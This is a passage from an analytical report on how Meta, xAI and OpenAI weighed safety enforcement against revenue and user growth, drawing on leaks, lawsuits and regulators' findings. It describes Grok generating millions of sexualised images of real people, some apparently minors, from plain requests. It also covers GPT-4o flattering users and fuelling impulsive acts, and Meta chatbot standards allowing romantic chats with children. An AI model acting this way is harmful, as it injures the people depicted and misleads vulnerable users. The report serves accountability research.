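Of the other records, the revenue guardrail best helps show which reading is closer to the truth. A company that feared wrongful bans would limit how many honest advertisers it blocked. Meta's guardrail counted lost revenue, and the manager in charge pointed out that this included revenue from scam ads as well as from "benign" ads blocked by mistake. If revenue were not a motive, Meta should not have counted the loss of a scammer's money as a cost.

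Meta's reluctance to check advertisers' identities also suggests that concern about wrongful bans doesn't fully explain its weak enforcement. Identity checks make scamming harder and give honest advertisers a way to clear their names, so a company worried about wrongful bans should favor them. Meta's staff thought that checking every advertiser would reduce scams and that the checks could be introduced in any country within six weeks. They estimated the cost at about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of total revenue from blocking advertisers who remained unverified. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools. He also said Meta had rejected one verification company because its process was too slow, regardless of price. Slow checks do burden honest businesses, and some of the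 lost revenue would have come from them.

The higher auction prices are consistent with either interpretation. Charging suspected scammers more does less harm than a ban to those who turn out to be honest, and according to Stone it reduced Meta's revenue slightly. But Meta kept showing ads from people it considered likely scammers, when it could have held those ads until someone had checked them.

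The records suggest that Meta counted lost revenue as a cost of enforcement and was probably also concerned about wrongful bans. They don't show who chose 95% or what reasons that person gave.

### The China crackdown and its reversal

Meta's handling of Chinese advertisers comes close to showing a company withdrawing an effective measure because it cost revenue.

China blocks Meta's platforms at home but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta earned $18.4 billion from these advertisers in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue. Its staff calculated that 19% of the money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta set up a team to deal with the problem, and the share fell to 9% in the second half of 2024.

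The team then paused its work, which a document from late 2024 attributes to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive). Meta disbanded the team and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. By mid-2025, banned ads' share of Meta's revenue from China had risen back to about 16%.

At 2024 levels, the fall from 19% to 9% was worth about $1.8 billion a year in advertising. Meta would have lost less than that, because it sells the space to the next bidder in the auction.

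Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. He said Zuckerberg told staff to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. Lazarus (2025) reported in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* that Stone made a similar argument on the social network Threads and added that the teams had doubled their target for reducing scams.

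The figures show that Meta could halve the share of banned ads within months, but they are weaker evidence about why the share rose again. Honest companies advertise more before Christmas, which would lower the share late in any year, and scammers may have found ways around the new controls. The best check would be to compare Chinese advertisers with those elsewhere over the same months. Stone said that scams were "spiking across the internet", but also that user reports of scam ads on Meta's platforms had fallen by more than half over roughly the same period. If both statements are true, a worldwide surge doesn't easily explain why the share of banned ads rose among Meta's Chinese advertisers.

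Meta's motive is clearer in its treatment of advertising agencies, where it withdrew a measure against a known harm to gain revenue. It sells most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies, which recruit smaller ones. In 2023 it stopped verifying new agencies because of the "high harm" they caused. After the change of strategy in 2024, it lifted that freeze to "unlock" revenue. The newly verified agencies brought in advertising worth $240 million a year, and half of it broke Meta's rules. According to Stone, Meta reimposed the freeze late the same year because of the agencies' misconduct.

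By February 2025, Meta's managers had given up trying to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" coming from China. Stone later said this was part of an effort to focus on the most serious harms worldwide.

Three months later, staff examined 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a single month. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts with special protections for Meta's partner agencies. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million a month of the harmful ads, and first wanted to make sure that colleagues working on advertising growth would not object. Stone said the numbers were not final and that Meta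 had removed many dozens of accounts, but he did not supply other figures. The colleague's reply is the plainest statement in the leak of a commercial reason for limiting enforcement, though it was one employee's answer and not a decision by Meta's leadership.

### Large accounts, regulated countries and self-protection

Meta seems to have been more lenient with valuable accounts. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Reuters reports no reply from Meta on this point. However, these figures don't compare equally suspicious accounts. An advertiser with 500 strikes across 200,000 ads has broken the rules at a far lower rate than one with eight strikes across 100. An auditor would need the number of strikes per ad, or per dollar spent.

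The protections for Chinese agencies give a fairer comparison, because the ads being compared had triggered the same systems and were equally suspect. Meta's software often took down an ordinary advertiser's ad as soon as it was flagged. A flagged ad from one of the large agencies stayed up and kept earning money until a person had reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Meta called this "mistake prevention".

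Horwitz tested this in November 2025 with ads promising a return of 10% a week. Meta's systems shut the ads down in an early test without an agency. When Horwitz bought access to agency accounts through resellers, the ads ran and reached more than 20,000 people. One reporter spending about $300 can't establish how often this happens, but the result is what one would expect from the documents. After Reuters asked about Meta's public directory of partner agencies, Meta deleted it and said it was reviewing the programme.

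There is stronger evidence that Meta enforced its rules more strictly where it faced penalties. In October 2024, executives presented Zuckerberg with a plan that concentrated on countries where they expected regulators to act soon. According to a document from the following month, likely fines were smaller than the revenue at stake, and leadership would act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

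Taiwan's regulators told Meta it would have to verify all advertisers and pay $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified one. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, which has a similar rule, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29%. Taiwan's government reports a much larger fall, 96% for investment scams, but it had also built its own system for scanning ads and a website where citizens could report them.

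Even in Taiwan, enforcement cost Meta less than it seemed to, because when verification blocked an ad there, Meta's software showed it more often in other countries. Staff noted that both the revenue and the harm had moved elsewhere. A regulator who looked only at Taiwan's figures would not have known that part of the improvement came from moving harm to other countries. In Japan, where Meta feared a similar law, it cleaned up the results of the ad searches it expected regulators to run, and Japan did not adopt one.

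Meta has since gone further without a worldwide legal duty to do so. Meta (2026) announced that verified advertisers would account for 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of that year, up from 70%, and that the rest would come from low-risk businesses. By then it faced political pressure and lawsuits over the Reuters reports, so the announcement is weak evidence of what it would have done unprompted.

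The records are less clear on whether Meta enforced rules that protected itself more strictly than rules that protected others. In 2022 it classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to focus on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, partly because such scams could upset advertisers and public figures and so reduce revenue. That is consistent with Meta putting its own interests first. But by early 2023 it had also laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. A company trying to protect its best customers would be unlikely to do that, so general cost-cutting is a better explanation for the layoffs.

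### The European Commission's preliminary finding

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission reached a provisional view of the same conduct, accusing Meta of failing to protect people on Facebook and Instagram from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission's investigation, which began in April 2024, found millions of deceptive ads that had appeared billions of times on users' screens in the EU.

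According to the Commission, Meta did not properly assess how likely or serious the risk was. For example, it paid too little attention to ads in which AI-generated versions of public figures claim to have made money from an investment. The Commission also faulted Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk and for giving users poor tools to report them. The risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. The Commission's suggested remedies include verifying advertisers, training reviewers better and sharing warnings with banks.

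Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), it said it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year. Meta can now examine the Commission's file and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

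The Commission's announcement includes no finding about motive. The law doesn't require one, because a platform that fails to take reasonable and effective measures is in breach whatever the reason. Two American lawsuits against Meta do focus on financial motive. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements* (2026) reports that Santa Clara County accuses Meta of knowingly profiting from scam ads. Meta strongly disagrees with the Virgin Islands' allegations.

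### Cross-check, a programme for prominent accounts

Meta was also lenient with many celebrities and politicians, who often pay it little or nothing but attract the audience it sells to advertisers. In 2013 it began keeping lists of accounts whose posts would get extra review before being removed, a programme that became known as cross-check. Facebook's *Policy Advisory Opinion Request* (2021), written shortly before the company renamed itself Meta, put the number of listed users and organisations at about 550,000.

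The request went to the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions. The Wall Street Journal had just revealed details of cross-check from documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had taken from the company. According to Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*, the documents included a 2019 internal review that called the favouritism "not publicly defensible".

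The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (December 2022) explains how the lists worked. If Meta's systems or reviewers decided that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, Meta usually removed it. A listed user's post stayed up while it went through as many as four more rounds of review, the last by senior executives. Decisions took more than five days on average, about 12 days for posts from the United States, and 222 days in one case. Meta told the Board that posts get most of their views soon after they go up, so a prohibited post could reach most of its audience before Meta removed it.

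The best-known example involves the Brazilian footballer Neymar, who posted a video containing intimate images of another person without that person's consent. The video got 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram before Meta took it down, a delay Meta blamed on a backlog. The normal penalty was to disable the account, but Meta only removed the content. It later announced a deal for Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook. The sequence looks bad, but Meta's Oversight Board did not establish that the prospect of a deal influenced the penalty.

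Meta defended cross-check as a way to prevent wrongful removals, such as those of posts by journalists reporting from war zones or people who repost abuse to condemn it. The Board accepted that a company making 100 million enforcement attempts a day needs some protection against mistakes. Meta could also show that reviewers reversed between 30% and 90% of the original decisions against listed users, depending on the period.

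At the top of that range, cross-check saved nine legitimate posts for every violation it left up. At the bottom, Meta's own reviewers judged that 70% of the posts it kept online broke the rules. In 2021 Meta introduced a better way to find mistakes, a system that chose posts from any user according to features such as the topic and the likelihood of an error. Reviewers reversed a fairly steady 70–80% of the decisions it selected. Yet Meta guaranteed a review only to users on cross-check's lists. Other people's posts waited for whatever capacity remained, and Meta removed them by default if nobody reviewed them within a few days. A company mainly trying to avoid mistakes would have given priority to the posts chosen by the newer system.

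Meta's criteria for its lists included how much money a business spent or generated and how senior the executives handling the complaint would be if something went wrong. At the time, 42% of the posts that went through the list-based review came from the United States and Canada, where 9% of Facebook's monthly users lived. Average revenue per person there was about three times as high as in Europe and 12 times as high as in the Asia-Pacific region. The Board concluded that the programme appeared "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns" than to protect human rights, which Meta had claimed was its aim.

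A celebrity raises both F and R in the ban threshold. A wrongful removal could cause a public row, and Meta told the Board it preferred to err towards leaving listed users' posts up because of "the perception of censorship". No document in the Board's opinion gives a dollar figure for that fear, so it's harder to separate from an honest concern about free expression than the "revenue impact" in the China records. The Board also had limited information because Meta refused to give it the list. Meta apparently never measured whether cross-check made decisions more accurate, so its defence is difficult to verify.

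### From social media to AI providers

An investigator can use Meta's records to decide what to ask an AI provider for. If the provider has a numerical threshold for bans, a limit on lost revenue or a list of accounts that need extra approval, or has tested safeguards that it later dropped, there will be a written record. Meta's numbers may not apply, however, because an AI provider earns its money differently.

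Meta earned more from a scam when more people saw it, whereas a flat subscription brings in the same fee however much the customer uses the service. With the earlier values of $50 for F and $250 for L, if a scammer pays $100 in subscription fees over several months and uses $110 of computing power, R is minus $10 and the ban threshold is only 13%. If the scammer instead pays by usage and spends $600, half of which covers computing costs, R is $300. That is more than L, so the provider gains by never banning the account. Meta's experience is therefore a better guide to customers who pay by usage than to heavy users on a fixed subscription.

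An AI provider that is short of computing power loses less by banning a customer, because it can use the freed capacity for others, just as Meta could sell a scammer's advertising space to the next bidder. But safeguards need computing power too. In 2023 Meta told its safety staff to limit their use of it because the company wanted it for virtual reality and AI. An AI provider faces the same choice with every check on a conversation, which uses hardware that could be serving a paying customer.

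Outsiders can also see advertisements, unlike conversations with a chatbot. Singapore's police could collect examples of scams on Facebook, and a reporter could buy ads to see whether Meta would stop them. Victims can rarely trace a scam to a particular AI model, so L is smaller for an AI provider and outside evidence is scarcer. But reading private conversations is far more intrusive than reviewing ads meant for the public, so an AI provider can have better reasons than Meta for looking less closely.

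The problem with agencies applies more directly to AI providers. Meta often didn't know who was advertising, because its large partners shared accounts with smaller agencies whose clients kept changing. AI providers that sell through cloud companies, or to businesses with many users of their own, can know just as little about who is breaking the rules. Closing an intermediary's account cuts off its honest clients along with the scammers, so both R and F are high and the provider has a reason to tolerate a good deal of abuse.

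Cross-check has a less obvious counterpart at AI companies. One reason Meta listed people was that they could complain to its senior executives, and an AI provider's largest business customers can do the same. A provider doesn't gain an audience by indulging a celebrity, though, because chatbot users have no followers on the service.

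## Checking whether growth targets override safeguards

Meta's revenue guardrail limited enforcement based on how much revenue would be lost. A provider can weaken enforcement without such a limit if it judges staff by how quickly product use grows. A company trying to catch up with rivals may value even users who bring in no money, because user growth helps it attract investors. That value adds to R, the revenue term in the ban threshold.

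### How a growth target makes a safeguard look like a loss

Suppose a provider tells its image generator team to raise average use from 600 to 630 seconds per user per day. The provider's rules forbid sexual images of real people, but 1% of users spend 1,800 seconds a day making them. Making those images accounts for 18 seconds of the 600-second average.

The team runs an A/B test, giving a filter to one randomly chosen group of users and comparing them with a group that doesn't get it. The filter stops every prohibited image and affects nobody else. The test shows a 3% fall in use, from 600 seconds to 582, so the team now needs 48 more seconds, instead of 30, to reach its growth target. The people in the photographs may not be users, so the test doesn't measure how the filter helped them.

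Deadlines add to the problem because each week of safety review delays the growth that managers are waiting for. If reviewers can't keep up, the feature may launch before they finish. Safety staff can prevent that only if they have enough people to examine each launch and the authority to stop it. Without that authority, they can only send warnings, which a manager with a growth target can reject.

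Nobody in this sequence has to want the abuse. The provider could also remove much of the pressure by leaving prohibited use out of its metric. Both groups in the example would then show 582 seconds, and the filter would cost the team nothing. An investigator should therefore ask how the provider defines its growth metric, and then request four kinds of record:

- Launch criteria, meaning the written conditions a feature had to meet before release. They show whether a bad safety result could have stopped the launch, and who could waive it.
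- Results of experiments on safeguards, including those the provider never introduced.
- Staffing by month, with each team's duties and its power to delay a launch.
- Warnings from staff, with the date, the recipient and the reply. A reply that cites lost use is evidence of motive, while silence may only mean that nobody read the warning.

### Grok before its image editor reached every X user

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. By late 2025 xAI also owned the social network X, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The fullest account of xAI's internal decisions is *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post article by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, based on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI.

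Grok used to rank dozens of places below ChatGPT among the free apps in Apple's App Store. After Musk left his government post in May 2025, he pressed xAI to make Grok more popular. Two people told the Post that he repeatedly promoted a metric called "user active seconds" in meetings, which measured how long people spent talking to the chatbot. This metric rises whether people keep talking because the conversation is useful or because it is hard to leave.

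The Post had no document setting out the metric, but it obtained the instructions for xAI's AI companions, which are chatbots that play a character. One instruction told the companion to create a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now". Ani, an anime-style companion, had instructions to be extremely jealous and "always a little horny". These instructions are good evidence that xAI used sexual and emotional content to hold people's attention, but they concern fictional characters, not pictures of real people.

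xAI also relaxed its precautions on sexual material. It had originally advised the workers who label Grok's outputs to skip such material, so that the model wouldn't learn to produce it. By summer 2025 that had changed, according to two people. A worker on the image generator, who often saw requests to "undress" someone from that spring onwards, estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. In August xAI introduced "Spicy Mode", which let users of Grok's website generate adult content, including full nudity.

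Two people said X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's existing filters mostly looked for copies of known abuse images, so they wouldn't automatically catch a newly edited photograph. Users complained too, and one post in June 2025 about Grok's responses to such requests got more than 27 million views. Management therefore had reason to know about the problem six months before the launch that made it notorious.

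The safety teams at X also found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact. xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, according to two people cited by the Post, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) contrasts xAI's staffing figure with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users, but attributes the figure to internal documents rather than to people.

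The figure is weaker evidence than it first appears. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so it may never have been responsible for sexual images. X had its own safety teams, and a small group of senior leaders at xAI oversaw product safety and model behaviour. Three of those leaders announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. A low headcount can explain why a company missed a problem, but not why it failed to act on warnings it had received. To explain that failure, an investigator needs to know who could have delayed the launch and whether anyone asked them to.

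### The December launch and the rise in use

In December 2025 xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account alter a picture. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts that day and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

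Musk's companies gained users during the scandal. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, though he didn't mention the images. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than over the same dates in December, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by the Post. The app entered the App Store's top ten, and Musk boasted about its rankings.

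The rise in downloads shows that the scandal didn't immediately drive users away, so the provider's own loss from the violations (L) was probably small at first. It doesn't show how many of the new users wanted sexual images, or that xAI launched the editor without safeguards to increase downloads. News coverage made Grok better known, and Musk was also promoting a new model at the time.

### Counting the images

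Three groups measured what Grok's account was posting. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation, produced the estimate of 3 million. Conger and colleagues made a separate count for The New York Times. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, published its results in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

| Source | Dates | Images examined | What counted | Share |
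|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 | A person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000, with no filter for content | People in minimal attire | 53% |

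CCDH used AI to help classify its sample and found 12,995 sexualised images, including 101 that appeared to show children. It then multiplied each share of the sample by the total number of images Grok had posted in the 11 days, about 4.6 million. This gave 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation.

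With a random sample of that size, chance alone would move the estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images. A standard calculation gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for classifier errors or misjudged ages.

CCDH's definition matters more than its sampling error. CCDH counted swimwear and did not check whether the person pictured had consented, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would qualify. Its total is not a count of nude images or victims. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women. They used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether an image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Their lower estimate of 1.8 million still supports the conclusion that sexual images were a large part of what Grok posted.

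AI Forensics collected its 20,000 images separately from CCDH and mostly before Musk's post of 31 December. People were already asking for such pictures, so his post seems to have added to an existing practice. About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be under 18. That is higher than CCDH's 0.5% because AI Forensics counted every apparent minor, whatever they were wearing.

AI Forensics also gathered 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and found that simple requests were enough, so users didn't have to trick the system. This matters for xAI's defence because a provider can more easily excuse missing a well-disguised violation than fulfilling a plainly worded request for one.

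### The January restrictions

X first responded, on 8 or 9 January, by limiting image generation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all afterwards, according to AI Forensics, which argued that X had monetised the restriction instead of removing the capability. Charging deters casual abuse and can make users easier to identify, so the change was not only a way to earn money. But subscribers could still use Grok for a prohibited purpose, and people without a subscription could still edit images by other routes, as The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported.

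About a week later X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to create images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that images of people in minimal attire had already fallen from about half of its sample to below 10% by 13–14 January. Part of that fall may be due to the change in who could use the tool. Even so, a provider that can reduce such images this much within two weeks can't easily argue that a safeguard was technically impossible in December.

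The restrictions had several gaps. Grok's account refused most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Conger and colleagues found that the app and website, where users generate images in private, still allowed sexual content. The Post reported that X had promised to block images of real people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. Users in the United States could still make such images in the app after the announcement.

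That qualification resembles the pattern of a company enforcing its policies more strictly where regulators can punish it. Musk presented the qualification as a principle, saying that Grok obeys the laws of each country or state. But X also declared "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity without limiting that promise to particular countries. X should have enforced the promise in every country if it applied worldwide.

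Five months later, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. Some of the deepfakes may predate January, in which case the failure was in removing old material rather than blocking new requests.

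### xAI's defence and the evidence of motive

Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". CCDH's figures are consistent with that statement, because its count included images of children in swimwear or underwear. He also said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might occasionally cause something unexpected, and that the company fixes such bugs immediately. He warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

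The company has since placed even more of the blame on users. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly generating child sexual abuse material, its first such case. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) includes the company's latest full statement, from November. A spokesperson for SpaceX's AI business said that those responsible had deliberately violated the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The spokesperson added that the company had "acted promptly" to tighten its protections and was still testing and adjusting them.

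Some users probably did work around the safeguards, especially after January. But that defence doesn't explain the earlier period well, because AI Forensics found that ordinary requests had been enough and staff had warned about the problem months before.

xAI loosened its approach to adult sexual content openly, through Spicy Mode and the companions. It left its rules against sexualising children and non-consensual nudity largely unenforced on X. It also launched the editor without an effective block on undressing real people, a safeguard that it managed to add in January.

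The evidence of motive is strong for the first of these and incomplete for the other two. Former employees described the sexual content as part of a push for more use, and the companions' instructions support their account. No published record shows anyone at xAI rejecting a filter for the image editor because it would reduce use. Musk also promoted Grok as an edgier alternative to what he considered "woke" chatbots. A company with departing leaders and unclear responsibilities could also have made the same mistake without considering growth.

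Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an automated French summary of a Wired article, reports that Virginia and Oregon accuse SpaceX of keeping safeguards weak to attract users to a lagging product. The complaints reportedly cite safety instructions saying to assume good faith and that "teenage" or "girl" does not necessarily mean a minor. If the instructions are authentic, they show that someone wrote down a lenient standard, but not why they did so.

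French prosecutors suspect that the deepfakes controversy itself "may have been deliberately generated" to inflate the value of X and xAI, according to eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. This claim goes much further than under-enforcement, and it remains a suspicion. Musk called the French summons and the search of X's offices a "political attack" (Free Malaysia Today's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026)). He did not appear for questioning in April. In May the case passed to investigating judges, and the prosecutor asked them to place Musk and his companies under formal investigation (Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026)).

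None of the main regulators had announced a finding on the Grok images by early December 2026. The European Commission opened its case in January, and Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open on 3 December. She notes that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, also opened an investigation in January. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, says Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and is still gathering evidence. Ofcom had earlier decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)).

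Records that could establish the motive may well exist. AI Forensics notes that the Commission ordered X to preserve all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The most useful records would be the replies to the safety teams' messages and any test of the image editor with a filter switched on.

### OpenAI's flattering model and its growth targets

OpenAI has published more than xAI about how one of its launches went wrong. The case concerns a rule for the model's behaviour rather than a usage policy, but staff were under similar pressure. OpenAI's guidelines already barred its models from sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them just to please them. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that badly broke this rule. The updated model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

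In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened another that had kept flattery in check. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI launched it and later called that decision "the wrong call".

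Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (The New York Times, 2025) that users who had the flattering version of ChatGPT were more likely to come back daily. That made the flattery valuable to OpenAI, which wanted regular users.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. This directly addresses the weakness by letting a tester's judgement outweigh a favourable metric. An auditor could check whether OpenAI has kept the promise by asking for every launch since then in which testers' judgement and the metrics disagreed.

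OpenAI had the rule, but its launch process had never included a test for it. The company says that users' favourable response outweighed its testers' doubts, which links the metric to the decision more clearly than in the Grok case. Its account doesn't show that anyone knowingly accepted harm in return for growth. The testers' concerns were vague, and a company determined to keep the extra use would probably not have withdrawn the update so quickly.

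The pressure to grow continued after the correction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a memo telling staff that the company faced unprecedented competition and that users weren't connecting with the safer version of the chatbot. The memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that managers saw a tension between safety and popularity, but not that they removed a safeguard to meet the goal.

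OpenAI says it doesn't try to maximise attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said that it cares less about time spent than about whether users accomplish what they came to do, and that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. A target for daily users is consistent with that statement, but it still gives staff a reason to favour a flattering model, since flattery can also bring people back.

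In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, on the principle of treating adults like adults. OpenAI then postponed the feature, and the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI's current usage policy has no general ban on sexual content. Permitting erotica would openly loosen a restriction. Competitors were gaining users when Altman announced the change, but the timing alone doesn't show that growth motivated it, and the later retreat suggests that growth didn't override every objection.

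Advertising could have a more lasting effect because it changes how much a free user is worth to OpenAI. Altman called ads a last resort in 2024, but in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test them in the United States for users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to keep ads from influencing ChatGPT's answers and not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. An auditor could compare how OpenAI treated free accounts before and after the announcement, using accounts that its systems rated as equally suspicious. The announcement itself did not loosen any safety rule and is not evidence of weaker enforcement.

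### Meta's permissive rules for chatbots

At Meta, the written instructions themselves were lax. In August 2025 Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. It ran to more than 200 pages, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. Among other things, it allowed a chatbot to engage a child in conversations that were "romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

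Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He also acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. If he was right about the policies, the internal standards allowed conversations that the policies prohibited. An audit that checked only whether staff followed their instructions would have missed this problem, just as it would have missed the scams that Meta's advertising policy failed to cover.

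Horwitz also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too cautiously on chatbots and was unhappy that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. This could explain the leniency. It resembles Musk's push for more use of Grok and has the same weakness as evidence, since no published document connects Zuckerberg's complaint to the passage about children. The passage could also have come from careless drafting that several departments failed to notice.

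Internal messages that New Mexico filed in a court case against Meta come closer to showing that leaders overruled a safety warning. Reuters reported in January 2026 that child safety staff had objected to romantic AI companions for minors, and that employees who pushed for parental controls met resistance from the leaders of the AI group, who attributed the decision to Zuckerberg. Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of choosing documents selectively and said that Zuckerberg had wanted to keep explicit companions away from younger users. The messages show that safety staff lacked the authority to prevail, but they don't establish that Zuckerberg decided against them to increase use, since he also reportedly argued for giving users more choice.

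Meta tightened its rules after the first report. It said in August 2025 that it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version with parental controls. The suspension is better evidence of a change than the deletion of the passages, because removing a product from an entire age group reduces use more than editing guidance does. But the suspension came shortly before the New Mexico case was due to go to trial, so it is hard to tell how much Meta was motivated by concern for teenagers rather than concern about a verdict.

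## Checking whether large customers get exceptions

A growth target affects how a provider treats all its users, but a large customer can also negotiate exceptions for itself. Its contract may permit a use that the provider bans for everyone else, reduce monitoring through zero data retention or an approved opt-out from human review, or limit the provider's right to suspend the service.

A provider can agree to any of these terms for a good reason or as a concession to win a sale. The terms usually appear in a contract, unlike Meta's tolerance of hundreds of strikes from its largest advertisers. An auditor who can read the contract can compare what the provider promised the customer with what it tells the public.

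### Negotiated exceptions

A rule meant for the general public can block a specialist's legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. A health agency may well need answers about dangerous diseases that a provider would withhold from an anonymous user.

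Anthropic made broader exceptions for the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. By January 2026 the usage policy for the department's work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. The department's policy permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection.

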